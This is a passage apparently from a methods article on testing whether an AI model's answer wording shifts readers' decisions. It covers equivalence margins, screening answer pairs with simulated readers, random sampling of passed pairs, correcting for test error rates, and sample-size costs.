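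### Choosing the margin

One way to justify a margin is to work out how many decisions it would change. In the surgery example, willingness averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. If ratings follow a normal curve and everyone above 50 has the operation, 65.5% of patients go ahead. Lowering the average by 0.10 standard deviations reduces this to 61.8%, so nearly 4 in every 100 patients decide differently because of the wording, which seems like a lot for a major operation.

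If the developer will accept a change in only 1 decision per 100, the margin has to be about 0.027 standard deviations. Even if the presentation has no effect, showing that any effect is within that margin would take more than 23,000 people per version. A developer who can't recruit that many should report the margin the test used and how many changed decisions it could miss, instead of calling the answer invariant.

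Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect, which is about 0.41 with 100 people per group. This is reasonable in basic psychology, where it makes clear how little a small study can rule out. It is a poor rule for testing an assistant, though, because a developer could make the test easier to pass by recruiting fewer people. Drug regulators often set the margin themselves, and an outside body could do the same for assistants that give medical or financial advice.

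Whoever sets the margin has to do so before seeing the data, and the report should state the margin. Opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, so the evaluator may also need separate tests for the groups most likely to be affected.

### Screening a thousand pairs

Even with calibration, testing every answer on people costs too much, so a developer may use simulated readers to decide which pairs people should test. Suppose the presentation shifts people's conclusions in 100 of 1,000 pairs, and the simulator flags 60% of these harmful pairs (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

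| | Shifts people | Doesn't shift people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Passed | 40 | 720 | 760 |

The screen is useful even though most of the pairs it flags are false alarms. Harmful pairs make up 25% of the flagged pairs but only 10% of all pairs, so testing a flagged pair on people is two and a half times as likely to find a problem as testing a random pair.

A real screen could do much worse. In the journal archive that Cui and colleagues tested, models showed significant effects in 68% to 83% of the cases where people did not. If the same rates applied here, a developer who flagged every significant simulated shift would flag about 610 to 750 of the 900 harmless pairs. Flagging only shifts above a certain size would reduce that number but miss more of the harmful pairs.

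Testing the 240 flagged pairs on people can identify the 180 false alarms but not the 40 harmful pairs the simulator missed. The test would confirm the same 60 harmful pairs even if the simulator had missed 400 others.

### Testing the pairs that passed

The developer therefore needs a second stage, in which people also test a random sample of the 760 passed pairs. In a sample of 100, about 5 should be harmful. Each sampled pair represents 7.6 passed pairs, so finding 5 harmful ones suggests that the simulator missed about 38. Adding the 60 confirmed pairs gives an estimated total of 98 and a sensitivity of 61%, both close to the true values.

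The estimate is rough. Finding 5 harmful pairs in a sample of 100 is compatible with about 12 to 86 missed pairs in total. A smaller sample could be misleading, since a sample of 20 has about a one in three chance of containing no harmful pairs.

The sample also has to be random. Choosing the passed pairs that look most suspicious may turn up more harmful ones, but the sample won't represent the rest. A developer who wants to favour suspicious pairs can give them a higher chance of selection, record that chance, and use it to give those pairs less weight in the estimate.

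So far this assumes that tests on people are always right. If each has an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% chance of a false positive, the 100 sampled pairs will produce about 4 correct detections and 5 false ones. Taking all 9 at face value would suggest 68 missed pairs instead of 40. The developer can correct for this by subtracting the expected false positives and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

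(0.09 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 0.053

This is about 40 of the 760 passed pairs. The developer has to test the 9 again on new readers to find out which are harmful.

Detecting a shift of 0.10 standard deviations takes about 3,140 readers per pair. Testing the 240 flagged pairs and 100 passed ones therefore takes about 1.07 million readings, compared with 3.14 million for all 1,000 pairs. Developers can recruit fewer people by having each person read one version of several unrelated answers, but the total is still far beyond most budgets. A developer with less money can look only for larger shifts. Detecting shifts of 0.30 standard deviations in the same 340 pairs takes about 119,000 readings.

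The simulator's flags are much more useful for finding harmful pairs than for estimating how common they are. With the figures in this example, the correlation between being flagged and being harmful is only 0.28, so calibration would reduce the number of pairs people have to test by at most 8%. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with melanoma, which appeared in 1.8% of the skin images they studied. Their best model distinguished fairly well between images with and without melanoma, but using it reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to 1,296.

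The harmful pairs that passed may have something in common. If most contain a patient's story, for example, the developer should test the other passed pairs with stories on people before relying on the screen again. The developer may also lower the threshold for flagging, but then needs a new random sample to measure how many harmful pairs still pass.
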